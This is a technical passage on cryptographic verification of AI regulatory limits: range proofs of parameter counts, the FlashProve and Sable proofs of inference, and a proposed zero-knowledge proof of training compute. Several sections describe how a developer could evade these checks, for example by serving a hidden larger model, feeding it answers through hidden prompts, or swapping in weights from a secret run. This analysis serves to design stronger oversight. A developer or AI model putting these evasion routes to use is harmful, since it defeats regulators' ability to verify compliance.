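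Repeated questions are a bigger problem because each answer narrows the range for N. Suppose the regulator knows that N is at most 500 billion and asks whether it is at most 250 billion. For Llama 3.1 405B, the answer is no. It is also no for 375 billion, but yes for 437.5 billion and 406.25 billion. After these four answers, the regulator knows that N is between 375 and 406.25 billion. Nine answers would give N to within a billion, and 39 would give it exactly. Refusing to answer does not help much, because a developer that could prove "yes" would normally do so, and a refusal therefore probably means "no".

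The exact total also reveals information about the model's dimensions. Every term in the formula contains the width d, so N is always a multiple of d. The largest power of two that divides 405,853,388,800 is 16,384, which is the width of Llama 3.1 405B. A competitor could start from there and search for the other four dimensions.

Christ and colleagues note that the first range proof was part of a protocol for revealing a secret one bit at a time. Repeated proofs at different thresholds could likewise narrow down a model's size, so regulators should fix the thresholds in advance, keep them few and apply the same ones to every developer. They should also coordinate across countries. If one country learns that a model does not have fewer than 300 billion parameters and another learns that it has fewer than 500 billion, anyone who sees both results knows that its size is between those thresholds.

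### Measuring the file

A much simpler check, which needs no proof, is to look at the size of the encrypted weights, because encryption hides what is in a file but not how long it is. Similarly, visitors to Meta's Hugging Face page for Llama 3.1 405B who have not accepted the licence cannot open the files, but they can see a list of them with their sizes.

A 200 GB encrypted file contains 1.6 trillion bits. If each parameter takes at least 4 bits, the file holds at most 400 billion parameters. Padding the file can only raise this upper bound, so the bound stays valid.

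A proof based on file size depends on knowing the number of bits per parameter. At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 812 GB. That shows it has fewer than 500 billion parameters only if the inspector knows that each one takes at least 13 bits, because at 4 bits a file of that size could hold 1.6 trillion. The precision can also vary within a file. For example, the configuration file for an 8-bit copy of the model exempts the output table from the conversion. To get a safe upper bound, an inspector has to divide the file size by the lowest number of bits per parameter used anywhere in the file.

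Compression causes similar trouble, since a developer could shrink a file full of repeated values before encrypting it. The inspector cannot detect this from the encrypted file, so file length works best as an easy cross-check on the developer's other evidence.

### What the counting rule has to settle

The proof shows that the parameter count N, calculated by an agreed formula, is below 500 billion. Developers can build the same product in ways that give different values of N, so the rule must cover several cases that the formula for a plain dense model does not settle.

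Some models use the same weights in two places. If Meta had used one vocabulary table for both input and output, Llama 3.1 405B would have 403.75 billion parameters. A list of weights counts shared weights once, while a formula that adds up the tables counts them twice.

Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model. In its experiments with images, Meta trained an image encoder and an adapter to connect it to the language model, and left the language model's parameters unchanged. After such an addition, an old commitment to the language model would still match and the proof of its size would still be valid, although the total product had grown. Llama 3.1 405B could gain another 94 billion parameters and stay under the limit. A company might also keep thousands of adapters for different customers and load one at a time, so the rule must specify whether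 to count one or all of them.

Storing weights at low precision makes the file smaller but doesn't change the parameter count, provided the rule counts learned values rather than storage slots. Sparsity is harder to handle, because developers sometimes set a large share of a model's weights to zero to make it cheaper to run. Counting every weight, including the zeros, is easy and gives a safe upper bound. If the rule counts only non-zero weights, the developer has to check every weight inside the proof, which turns a calculation with five numbers into one with hundreds of billions. For a mixture of experts, the developer can prove both the total and the active parameter counts from one commitment by including the number of experts and the number used per token among the hidden dimensions.

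Finally, a developer may serve several models as one. It could train two models of 400 billion parameters each, send each question to whichever is better at the subject, and truthfully prove that each model is under the limit. A rule that counts every weight that can contribute to a reply would catch this, but it would also catch harmless arrangements. For example, Meta released a separate model, Llama Guard, to screen Llama 3's inputs and outputs, and the rule would need to define whether such a filter is part of the model.

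### The model behind the commitment

Even with a perfect counting rule, the proof applies only to the weights the developer chose to commit to. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, so a developer could commit to those weights, truthfully produce every proof described here, and still serve its customers a model with two trillion parameters. To rule that out, the developer would have to prove that its replies come from the committed weights.

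## FlashProve: proving that a reply came from the committed model

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a developer prove that a particular reply came from the weights behind a published commitment. Together with a proof that the commitment covers fewer than 500 billion weights, this would show that the model that produced the reply is below that size. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mainly discusses the risk that a routing service or an attacker secretly substitutes another model, though it also mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

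Proving which version of a model is running received considerable attention at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, whose organisers think current methods can do it.

Until recently, proofs of inference (running a finished model) were much too slow. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, reports that in 2024 zkLLM proved single passes through models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. A year later, zkGPT proved inference for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. zkLLM already combined the two main techniques used in FlashProve and Sable, the sumcheck protocol for matrix products and lookup tables for most other steps. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) presents another system for verifying a language model's inference from end to end.

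### Committing to the weights

The developer first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes for the 400-billion-parameter model that Anthropic tested. FlashProve encodes the weights with a Reed–Solomon code and builds a Merkle tree over the result. The code treats a list of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at more points than it has coefficients. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at only a limited share of the points, so changing one weight changes much of the encoded list. A verifier who checks a few random positions will very probably notice the change.

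However, each check reveals a little about the weights. Solberg's own system, also called Sable, uses a plain Merkle root, and every proof opens 153 random positions in each encoded column of weights. Solberg calculates that a customer could recover the whole model by linear algebra after about 19,000 proofs. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve uses a hiding commitment, which keeps the weights secret but supports only a limited number of proofs. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar figure of roughly 16 million. One chip working at the speed Anthropic measured would take almost five years to reach the limit, but a company proving many replies on many chips would need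 new commitments more often. Each time, it would have to show that the new commitment holds the weights covered by its size claim.

### Replacing the model with whole-number arithmetic

A cryptographic proof needs a computation with a single correct result, but chips normally run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. The rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the number of requests the chip is handling at once. The same weights and prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers on different runs, and sometimes a different token.

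FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules, so the proof applies only to that version. In tests on two sets of text, that version's most probable next token differed from the ordinary 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions, according to Solberg. A developer that wants to prove its exact replies must serve customers the whole-number version too.

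### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which the values for each token are multiplied by a table of weights. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a product without repeating the multiplication. FlashProve runs this protocol about 2,000 times for each inference, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026).

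Suppose two tokens have two values each, which form the rows of a table X, and the weights form a table W. The developer states their product, Y:

| X (inputs) | W (weights) | Y (stated product) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The verifier picks a random number r and blends two rows into one as (1 − r) × first + r × second. With r = 3, the rows of X blend into (7, 8) and the rows of Y into (91, 106). The verifier then blends columns the same way with another random number, say 2. The columns of W blend into (7, 9), and 91 and 106 blend into 121. If Y is correct, the blended row of X times the blended column of W must also equal 121, and 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 = 121. If the developer had changed the 50 in Y to 51, Y would have blended into 127 instead.

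So far the verifier has had to read all of X and W. Sumcheck avoids this by making the developer send a polynomial that runs through the terms of the sum, here

g(t) = (7 + t)(7 + 2t) = 49 + 21t + 2t².

g(t) equals the first term, 49, at t = 0 and the second, 72, at t = 1. The verifier checks that they add up to 121, picks a random t, say 5, and computes g(5) = 204. The developer then has to show that 204 is the product of 12, a blend of all the entries in X, and 17, a blend of all the entries in W. It proves the 17 using the commitment to the weights. The 12 depends on the output of the model's previous step, so another sumcheck is used to check it. In Sable, this chain of checks runs backwards from the reply to the prompt.

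A developer who started from the false value of 127 would have to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials with no power above t² agree at no more than two values of t. FlashProve's arithmetic wraps around at a prime of about 1.8 × 10^19, so a verifier who picks t at random from that many numbers will almost certainly catch the developer.

The number of rounds grows slowly with the size of the tables. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 16,384 terms takes 14 rounds. The developer's extra work is also modest, because it grows with the number of entries in the two tables, and the multiplication itself takes far more steps. Most of the work of proving inference therefore probably comes from the encoding, the hashing and the lookup tables.

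In practice, the developer derives the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it cannot choose them to its advantage, and the verifier does not have to be online to pick them. FlashProve also masks numbers such as the 17 above, which would otherwise reveal something about the weights.

### Lookup tables for the other steps

Models also use functions such as exponentials, which are hard to express as sums and products. The whole-number version uses a fixed table of inputs and outputs for these functions, and the developer proves that every input-output pair the model used appears in the table.

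Sable does this with a method called LogUp. Suppose a table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the model used the 4 twice and the 9 once. The developer commits to these counts and proves that

1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) = 0/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9)

at a random Z. If the model had used a 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), and no choice of counts on the right could match it. (For a real table, the system first combines each input and output into one number, using random multipliers.)

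Running one sequence of 16,384 tokens through a model of about 32 billion parameters requires roughly 7 × 10^11 lookups. Sable's arithmetic wraps around at about 2.1 billion, which is fast on a graphics chip but creates a loophole, because that many copies of the same false fraction would add up to zero. Solberg closes the loophole by splitting the lookups into groups of at most 1.07 billion.

### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

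Anthropic tested FlashProve on a public release of Llama 4 Maverick with 4 bits per weight. Maverick is an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400.7 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion are active. The work needed to produce a proof depends on the number of active parameters, but the commitment covers all the experts. The weights do not fit in the 80 GB of memory on one H100, so the program keeps them in the host computer's memory and passes them through the chip in pieces.

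One H100 proved about 111 tokens per second when it handled 24 requests together (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Each batch took almost four minutes. With one request at a time, the speed fell to 17 tokens per second. The only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*), so FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast.

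Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running Maverick on eight H100s. Per chip, proving still took about 72 times as long as generating the same tokens, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. Trusted hardware would link a reply to a model with much less computation, but the regulator would have to trust the chip and its maker.

The verifier does much less work than the prover. It downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and a proof of about 19 MB for each request, then checks the proof in 21 seconds on a single CPU thread, without needing a GPU or the weights.

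### What the Lean proofs cover

Claude wrote much of FlashProve, including code that people would struggle to audit line by line. Anthropic therefore stated and proved the system's main security properties in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking mathematical proofs. These properties are completeness (an honest developer's proof passes), soundness (a proof of a false statement almost never passes) and zero knowledge.

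These theorems are about the protocol. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Two programs check proofs. Lean guarantees that the slow one accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast one, written in C++, has given the same result as the slow one on every test proof, which is good evidence that it is correct but does not guarantee it.

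The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. This should worry the developer more than the regulator, because a bug there could leak the weights, for example by masking two proofs with the same random numbers, but it cannot make a sound checker accept a false statement. The regulator should worry more about the fast checker, and can run the slow one instead for an important case.

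The Lean proofs do not show that the committed weights are the ones the regulator cares about, or that the whole-number version of the model behaves enough like the product on sale.

### Proving whole replies with Sable

By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only the most probable next token after a given stretch of text. Sable confirms the whole reply, including each token, the point where the reply stops, and the random choices made in generating it.

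Models usually pick at random among the probable next tokens, so a proof has to establish where the randomness came from. In Sable, the customer sends a random number with the prompt, and the system mixes it with the prompt and the commitment to produce the seed for all the choices. The server then has only one correct reply, though it could refuse to answer until it receives a favorable number.

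| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion active | about 32 billion parameters, all active |
| Longest sequence | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time compared with inference | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | about 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Checking time on a processor | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
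| Hides the weights | yes | no |
| Covered by one proof | one token by default | the whole reply |

The proving times are not directly comparable because Sable's baseline is its own program for running the whole-number model, while FlashProve's is vLLM. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents.

Exactness also reduces quality somewhat. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, the whole-number version picked the same most probable token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. The effect on finished answers seems smaller. On two newer Qwen models, scores on a general-knowledge test and a school mathematics test stayed within two percentage points of the originals. A company might accept this loss for an inspection, but perhaps not for all its customers.

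A regulator of closed models would want a proof that hides the weights, as FlashProve's does, and covers the whole reply, as Sable's does. Solberg plans to add outer layers to Sable that hide the weights and shrink the proof. For closed models, Sable would also need a proof that every committed weight lies in the allowed range, since nobody outside the company could check this by recomputing the commitment.

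### Which architecture facts become public

FlashProve hides the weights, but Anthropic does not promise to hide the architecture, and Maverick's was already public. A developer of a closed model would almost certainly have to disclose most of its architecture, because the verifier has to know how many matrix products to check and how they fit together. The number of rounds in each sumcheck also reveals roughly how large the tables are. The verifier needs the lookup tables and rounding rules too. In Sable, a public registry supplies a fingerprint of all these constants, because a server that supplied its own could choose tables that worked in its favor.

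If the developer does disclose the dimensions, verifying the size claim takes hardly any further work. Anyone can calculate the parameter count from them, and the proof of a reply shows that a model with those dimensions produced the reply. The Reed–Solomon code also limits the count, because a valid proof shows that each encoded list comes from a polynomial with no more than a set number of coefficients.

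A developer who wants to keep the dimensions secret could pad the model with zeros until every dimension is a power of two, which suits sumcheck best, and reveal only the padded dimensions. Llama 3.1 405B would go from 126 layers to 128, from a feed-forward width of 53,248 to 65,536, and from a vocabulary of 128,256 to 131,072. Its main width and the width of its key-value heads are already powers of two. The padded model would have about 490 billion parameters, so the verifier could tell that the real one has fewer than 500 billion without learning the exact count. The proof would cover about a fifth more weights than the real model has.

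Llama 3.1 405B is a lucky case. A model with a width of 17,000 would have to pad it to 32,768, nearly doubling the size of most of its tables and quadrupling some. The padded total could then be far above the limit even if the true count was well below it. To avoid this, the developer could keep the true dimensions in a separate commitment, prove the parameter count from them, and prove that every weight outside them is zero. Other steps would also have to change. For instance, the model rescales its values by a factor that depends on the width, so that factor would have to stay hidden too. Guo and colleagues did something comparable for convolutional networks, but doing it for a language model of this size would take much more work.

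A proof of inference does not solve the padding problem for lower bounds. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on verifying commercial services, cites a "Hollow-LLM attack" in which the committed weights are computationally trivial.

### What spot checks say about unproved replies

Large providers are unlikely to prove every reply, because proving a reply takes 70 times as much computation as producing it. Proving one reply in 100 would add about 70 per cent to a provider's total computation, while proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1 per cent. A regulator would therefore have to check a small sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

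The developer must not know in advance which replies the regulator will check. FlashProve makes this possible because it can produce proofs after the replies are sent. Inspectors could use the service through ordinary accounts, keep the replies, and ask for proofs of some of them a week later. Proving a thousand full-length requests would take one H100 about two and a half hours.

If 1 per cent of all replies came from a hidden larger model, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them with a probability of about 1 in 23,000. If only 0.1 per cent did, the sample would miss them all more than a third of the time. Sampling is therefore good evidence about what most users get, but it can easily miss a model that the developer keeps for a few customers or its own staff. If the developer treats business customers differently, replies sent to the inspectors' accounts are not a random sample.

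Spot checks can also apply within a single reply. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the server commit to a record of the whole computation and then reveal a few randomly chosen paths through it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. However, the verifier sees the entries on those paths, and a server that falsified only a small part of the computation might go undetected. Substituting a whole model should be easy to catch because it would change nearly every entry, provided the verifier knows what the entries should be.

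### How a larger model could still answer

Passing a check on a single token is weak evidence that the reply came from the committed model. Suppose a developer commits to a small model but serves a large one, and the two agree on the next token 70 per cent of the time. A check at one random position would then miss the substitution 70 per cent of the time. If the developer is supposed to serve the exact whole-number version and always choose the most probable token, a few dozen checks would almost certainly expose the substitution, because one token that the developer cannot prove is enough to reveal it.

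If the developer serves the ordinary floating-point version, the regulator has to count failures. At the rates measured for Maverick, an honest developer would fail about 8 checks in 100, compared with 30 for a dishonest one. These rates are easy to tell apart, but the gap would shrink if the developer had trained the small model to imitate the large one.

FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply but doesn't require each one to be the most probable. This suits services that choose tokens at random, but it also makes cheating easier. A server could write the reply with the large model and still pass by choosing only tokens that meet the looser standard under the small model. FlashProve can't rule this out because it doesn't check the random choices. Sable can, because the customer's random number leaves the server no choice of tokens.

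A developer could also evade the check by using hidden instructions. Many companies put their own text before the customer's prompt. A developer could have its large model answer the question, place that answer in the hidden text, and tell the small model to copy it. The proof would be valid because the small model did produce the reply from that input. Solberg requires the customer to see the entire input and reject any proof that includes a hidden part. A company that considers its instructions confidential might show them only to the regulator. The problem remains for assistants that use search engines and other software, because the results can legitimately contain text written by another model.

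The limit on length is probably the most serious obstacle for now. FlashProve handles up to 1,024 tokens per request, or several hundred words, including the prompt, the reply and any hidden instructions. A developer could answer short questions with the committed model and send long documents and programming tasks to a larger one. Inspectors could not get proofs for those longer requests, whichever model had answered them. Sable's 16,384 tokens would cover many more requests, but attention already accounts for about half the work at that length, and its share grows with longer text.

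## A proposed zero-knowledge proof of training compute

FlashProve can show which weights produced a reply, but the amount of compute used in training can't be determined from the weights. To prove a bound on it, a developer has to prove facts about the training run itself, which may have used 16,000 chips for months. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design for such a proof, with compute thresholds like the EU's as its first use. They measured some of the components but had not built the whole system. The design covers the pre-training of dense models, and their estimates are for Llama 3.1 405B with an assumed training budget of $100 million.

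### Fixing the plan before training

The developer first writes a specification of one training step. It lists every operation, the dimensions of each matrix, the numerical precision and rounding, how the chips divide the work, the batch size, and the random seed that sets the data order. The developer hashes this specification, builds Merkle trees over the training data and the starting weights, and publishes a single hash of all three. For a compute limit, the hash also covers a list of claims, such as a maximum number of operations for the whole run. The developer makes this maximum public but keeps the specification secret.

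Older proofs of training could not hide the training procedure. Balan and colleagues point out that the proof, or the program that checks it, encodes the procedure, so anyone can read it. In the new design, the checking program is the same for every model and reads the training specification as a hidden input. It runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a program ran correctly without revealing its inputs. Outsiders could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate scale.

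A published hash could describe a run that the developer never intends to carry out. To rule this out, the auditor picks random examples from the committed data after seeing the hash. The developer trains on them for one step, starting from the committed weights, and proves that the step followed the specification. The developer cannot prepare this step in advance because it does not know which examples the auditor will pick. This "genesis proof" ties the specification to an actual computation, but it covers only one step and does not establish total compute.

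### Recording every step

At every training step, the chips hash six tables per layer: the layer's input and output, and four tables from its attention part. This produces 756 Merkle roots per step for Llama 3.1 405B. The developer publishes the roots in a chain where each entry depends on the one before, so the developer cannot later insert, remove or alter a step.

The developer doesn't store all these tables, since it can recompute them from the weights. One copy of the weights takes about 810 GB, so keeping the weights from the last 100 steps takes about 81 TB, which is modest for a large cluster. Keeping them from every step of a 100,000-step run would take about 81 PB. The developer can instead save occasional checkpoints and replay the training from them.

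The developer's record so far has no independent check, so the design adds a network tap. Chips in a large cluster sit in servers, called nodes, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The tap is a device that sits on the connection between nodes, copies the traffic, and hashes it into a Merkle tree. When the auditor asks about a number that crossed the network, the developer has to show the same number in its own record and in the tap's.

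In the stronger version of the design, the auditor owns and installs the taps. The weaker version uses programmable network cards to do the hashing and sign the result. Operators of existing clusters could adopt the cards sooner, but the auditor would have to trust the cards' firmware and supply chain.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes network taps among six possible layers of verification. It warns that capturing all the traffic between chips would require redesigned hardware, and that a tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the developer shares the key. Letting a tap read the traffic is a serious risk for a developer who wants to keep its weights private. In the set-up that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured, each chip sends its share of the weights to the others at every step, so in a large cluster the weights would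 pass through the taps. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the design of the taps, scan the finished devices and physically limit what the devices can transmit.

The traffic's format is also a problem, because Nvidia's communication library breaks tables up and sends partial sums in a layout that depends on its settings. Someone has to define a fixed layout before anyone can compare the traffic with the developer's tables.

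### Challenges after the record closes

Before training, the auditor picks a secret random number and publishes a commitment to it. When training ends, the auditor signs the last entry in the developer's chain, which fixes the record, and only then reveals the number. The number determines which steps, layers and table entries the developer must prove. A developer who knew these in advance could follow the specification only where it would be checked.

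To answer a challenge, the developer reloads the weights for the chosen step, reruns the computation on ordinary chips and passes the results to the virtual machine. The virtual machine checks that the values match the published roots, then recalculates a sample of them instead of repeating the whole training step. For example, multiplying 2,048 tokens by the query table in one layer of Llama 3.1 405B gives about 33.6 million results (2,048 × 16,384), each a sum of 16,384 products. The virtual machine recalculates 4,605 of them, about one in 7,300.

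The proposed proof works bit for bit in the floating-point arithmetic that the chips used, whereas FlashProve substitutes a whole-number version of the model. Rounding rules out the ordinary sumcheck protocol, which depends on regrouping sums, so the design relies on sampling instead.

### What 4,605 samples can miss

Suppose a share f of the entries in a table are wrong. One random entry is correct with probability 1 − f, so k random entries are all correct, and the auditor notices nothing, with probability

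(1 − f)^k.

For f = 1% and k = 4,605, this is 0.99^4605 ≈ 10^-20. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose k to reach that figure. For small f, (1 − f)^k is close to e^(−fk), and the natural logarithm of 10^20 is 46.05, so k has to be about 46.05 / 0.01 = 4,605. Smaller deviations are much harder to catch:

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them | Samples needed for 10^-20 |
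|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^-20 | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 46,000 |
| 0.01% | 63% | about 460,000 |

The figure of 10^-20 also applies only to a table that the auditor checks. Attention outputs take more work to recalculate, so the design samples only 500 of them, and a 1 per cent deviation among them would have a 0.7 per cent chance of going undetected.

The auditor cannot check every step. If 1 per cent of the steps in a run are false and the auditor checks 1,000 at random, the chance of finding no false step is 0.99^1000, or about 4.3 × 10^-5. This is the largest term in the designers' bound for a whole run, and it is far larger than 10^-20. If 0.1 per cent of the steps are false, the auditor misses them all 37 per cent of the time. A single false step in a run of 100,000 goes undetected 99 per cent of the time.

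Small errors inside a table hardly matter for a compute limit, because a developer cannot hide much training in 0.1 per cent of the entries. But a single false step can matter a great deal, because a developer could use it to bring in weights from another run.

### The running count

Each step proof carries a running total of operations,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t,

and shows that F(t) is no greater than the declared maximum. Suppose the 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B were spread evenly over 100,000 steps, at 3.8 × 10^20 each. With a declared maximum of 10^26, the developer could prove any step up to number 263,157 but none after that. Nothing would stop the chips from continuing, but the developer would have no valid proof for the later steps.

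The number of operations per step comes from the specification rather than a measurement, so the count can exclude operations that the chips repeat to recalculate discarded results, as entry 4E091 seems to have intended. The count also takes almost no computation, because for a fixed specification it is the number of steps multiplied by the operations in each. Nearly all of the design serves to show that the steps match the specification and that the developer took no other steps.

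As published, the design makes the running total public, so the auditor would learn the exact training compute and not only that it is below the limit. The developer could probably avoid this by committing to the total and giving a range proof, as it would for a parameter count.

The count covers only operations within the training run. US and EU rules sometimes also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The data commitment fixes the text but does not show where it came from, so the developer would need separate evidence of the compute used to generate any synthetic data.

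### From 500,000 times the cost to 10 per cent

The new design for zero-knowledge proofs of training has an estimated overhead of 2 to 10 per cent. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit judged that such proofs could not handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters, and proposed rerunning parts of the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues later estimated that proving a run would take about 500,000 times as much work as the run itself.

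Most of the difference comes from proving much less, since the older estimate assumes a proof of every operation in every step. With the sampling described above and circuits built for floating-point multiplication, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the proof of one full step to cost about $14,000 in computing. Proving all 100,000 steps this way would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. Sampling within each step and using these circuits therefore reduce the overhead from a factor of hundreds of thousands to about 14, and checking only a few steps accounts for the remaining reduction.

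The suggested audit consists of 10 full steps and 10,600 smaller checks, most of which cover a single operation. It would cost about $326,000, a third of 1 per cent of the budget. This audit does not provide the stronger guarantee of 4.3 × 10^-5, which assumes 1,000 sampled steps. Full proofs of that many steps would cost about $14 million, or 14 per cent of the budget.

Even $14,000 per step may be too low. The calculation assumes 2,048 tokens per step, but a run that covered Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens in 100,000 steps would process 156 million per step. Each weight's adjustment is a sum over all the tokens in the step, so recalculating a single adjustment would take far more multiplications than the estimate assumes. The assumed speed of the virtual machine is also approximate, and the designers say it may be optimistic.

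Most of the 2 to 10 per cent overhead comes from changes to the training itself. Making the chips produce repeatable results accounts for 1.6 to 8.2 percentage points, and hashing the tables for another 0.5 to 1.5. The hashing figure assumes a better program than the current one, which adds 1.6 to 3.3 per cent. The developer can combine its proofs into a file of about 200 KB, which the auditor could check on a laptop in milliseconds.

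Complete proofs now take much less computation too, but even at FlashProve's ratio of about 72 to 1, which covers only forward passes, no developer would pay for the equivalent of 72 extra training runs. Proofs of training will probably have to rely on sampling for a long time to come.

### Making training repeatable

A challenge works only if the developer can rerun a step and get the same bits. Rounding makes results depend on the order of additions, so the design fixes that order throughout.

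Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100s. It was 1.6 per cent for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent for 4,096 and 8.2 per cent for 8,192. Most of it came from the backward pass through attention, so training on very long documents would presumably slow down more. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B assumes that a measurement on one server applies to a cluster of thousands.

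Large runs also tend to split individual matrix products across the chips in a server, and those measurements do not cover this. The fastest method of combining the pieces was not repeatable for large messages, and the repeatable alternatives reduced bandwidth by 64 or 89 per cent. The designers propose a custom program for this step. They expect little effect on total training time, because chips can calculate while they communicate, but they have not tested this.

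Chips also make occasional silent errors, such as flipping a bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 of these in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. If 1,000 of 100,000 steps contained an error, a random sample of 1,000 steps would include about ten of them, and an honest developer's rerun might differ from its record at each one. The auditor would have to tolerate a few failures, which would give a dishonest developer some room to pass off small deviations as hardware faults.

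### How a developer could hide compute

The designers consider four ways to train with more compute than declared, and think an auditor could detect all of them for $15,000 to $25,000.

If the model is wider than specified, its tables have more entries, so the Merkle path to a chosen weight will not fit the declared shape. If the model has extra layers, the last declared layer's output will not match what enters the output table, the gradients will be wrong, and the nodes will exchange more data than expected.

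A developer might also train on more data than it committed to. With α times as much data, only 1/α of the batches come from the committed set, so the probability that Q random checks all miss the extra data is α^(−Q). To catch the extra data 99 per cent of the time, an auditor would need seven checks if the data had doubled and 49 if it had grown by 10 per cent. Extra data increases compute only if the developer takes more steps or uses larger batches. Larger batches would change the size of the recorded tables. To check for extra steps, the auditor compares the number of exchanges that the taps recorded with the number of steps in the developer's chain.

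These checks work well against cheating that affects much of the run, but a developer can concentrate its cheating in one place. It could train a model for months before the auditor installs the taps, then commit to the result as its "starting weights". The genesis proof does not prevent this, because it works equally well with trained weights.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proving the origin of the starting weights to a later extension. This should be feasible, since developers normally generate starting weights from a random seed and a simple formula, and an auditor could check a sample of the weights against that seed and formula. But the parties would first have to agree on the formulas and on how to store and round the numbers.

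The developer could also start training honestly and replace the weights halfway through with better ones from a secret run. Only one step would be false, so random sampling would almost certainly miss it. The auditor could probably prevent this with little extra computation by asking, at every step, for proof that a few hundred random weights had moved no further than one update allows. A sudden replacement would fail this test, and a gradual one would need many false steps, which ordinary sampling would catch.

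Both tricks require training outside the record, either on the same chips at another time or on chips the auditor doesn't know about. No proof about the recorded run can rule that out, so the auditor also needs an account of the developer's other computing.

### Runs that the design does not cover

The taps record only traffic between nodes. Chips in the same server exchange data over separate links, so when a developer splits matrix products within a server, there is no independent record of that part of the work. A possible remedy is for the chips to hash this traffic in a trusted execution environment, but current Nvidia chips lack the interface and speed to do so.

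Mixture-of-experts models are a larger gap, because they include DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. The specification cannot set in advance which experts will process which token. The developer would therefore have to commit to the router's choices at every step and prove that it followed them, including when two experts have equal router scores. The compute count would be easy to adapt, since each token uses a fixed number of experts.

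In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The model writes its own training data, so the developer cannot commit to that data beforehand. The developer would instead have to commit to the random seeds, then prove that the model produced the recorded attempts and that the scores were correct. The proposal recommends starting with mathematics and programming tasks that a fixed program can score. If a separate model gives the scores, its training would need a record as well. If a legal threshold covers all training, a proof of pre-training alone could not show that the total compute was below it, because the total would include reinforcement learning.

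Developers also spread training over several data centres, and different companies may control the connections between them. The auditor would need taps at every site and a way to combine their records despite delays and unsynchronised clocks.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months (until mid-2029, counting from June 2026), compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. The problem they consider riskiest is that nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, even one with only a million parameters. If such a proof is fundamentally impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

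Paul Wang, one of the designers, has since sought funding to develop the theory, starting with a bound on pre-training compute. In Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), Wang says the project would most likely fail by finding only protocols that are robust but too expensive, or affordable but open to attack. The gap between the $326,000 audit and the $14 million one suggests this worry is realistic.

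### What existing systems can prove

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a developer carried out each training update correctly from proofs that the finished model reaches a certain score. Only the first kind can support a compute count, and it has so far worked only for small models or small parts of large ones.

*zkDL* (2023) claimed to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. Balan and colleagues report that it takes under a second per update for a network of 10 million parameters. Kaizen (2024) takes about 15 minutes per update for an image network of similar size, but Allen and colleagues say its main advance was combining the proofs of many successive updates.

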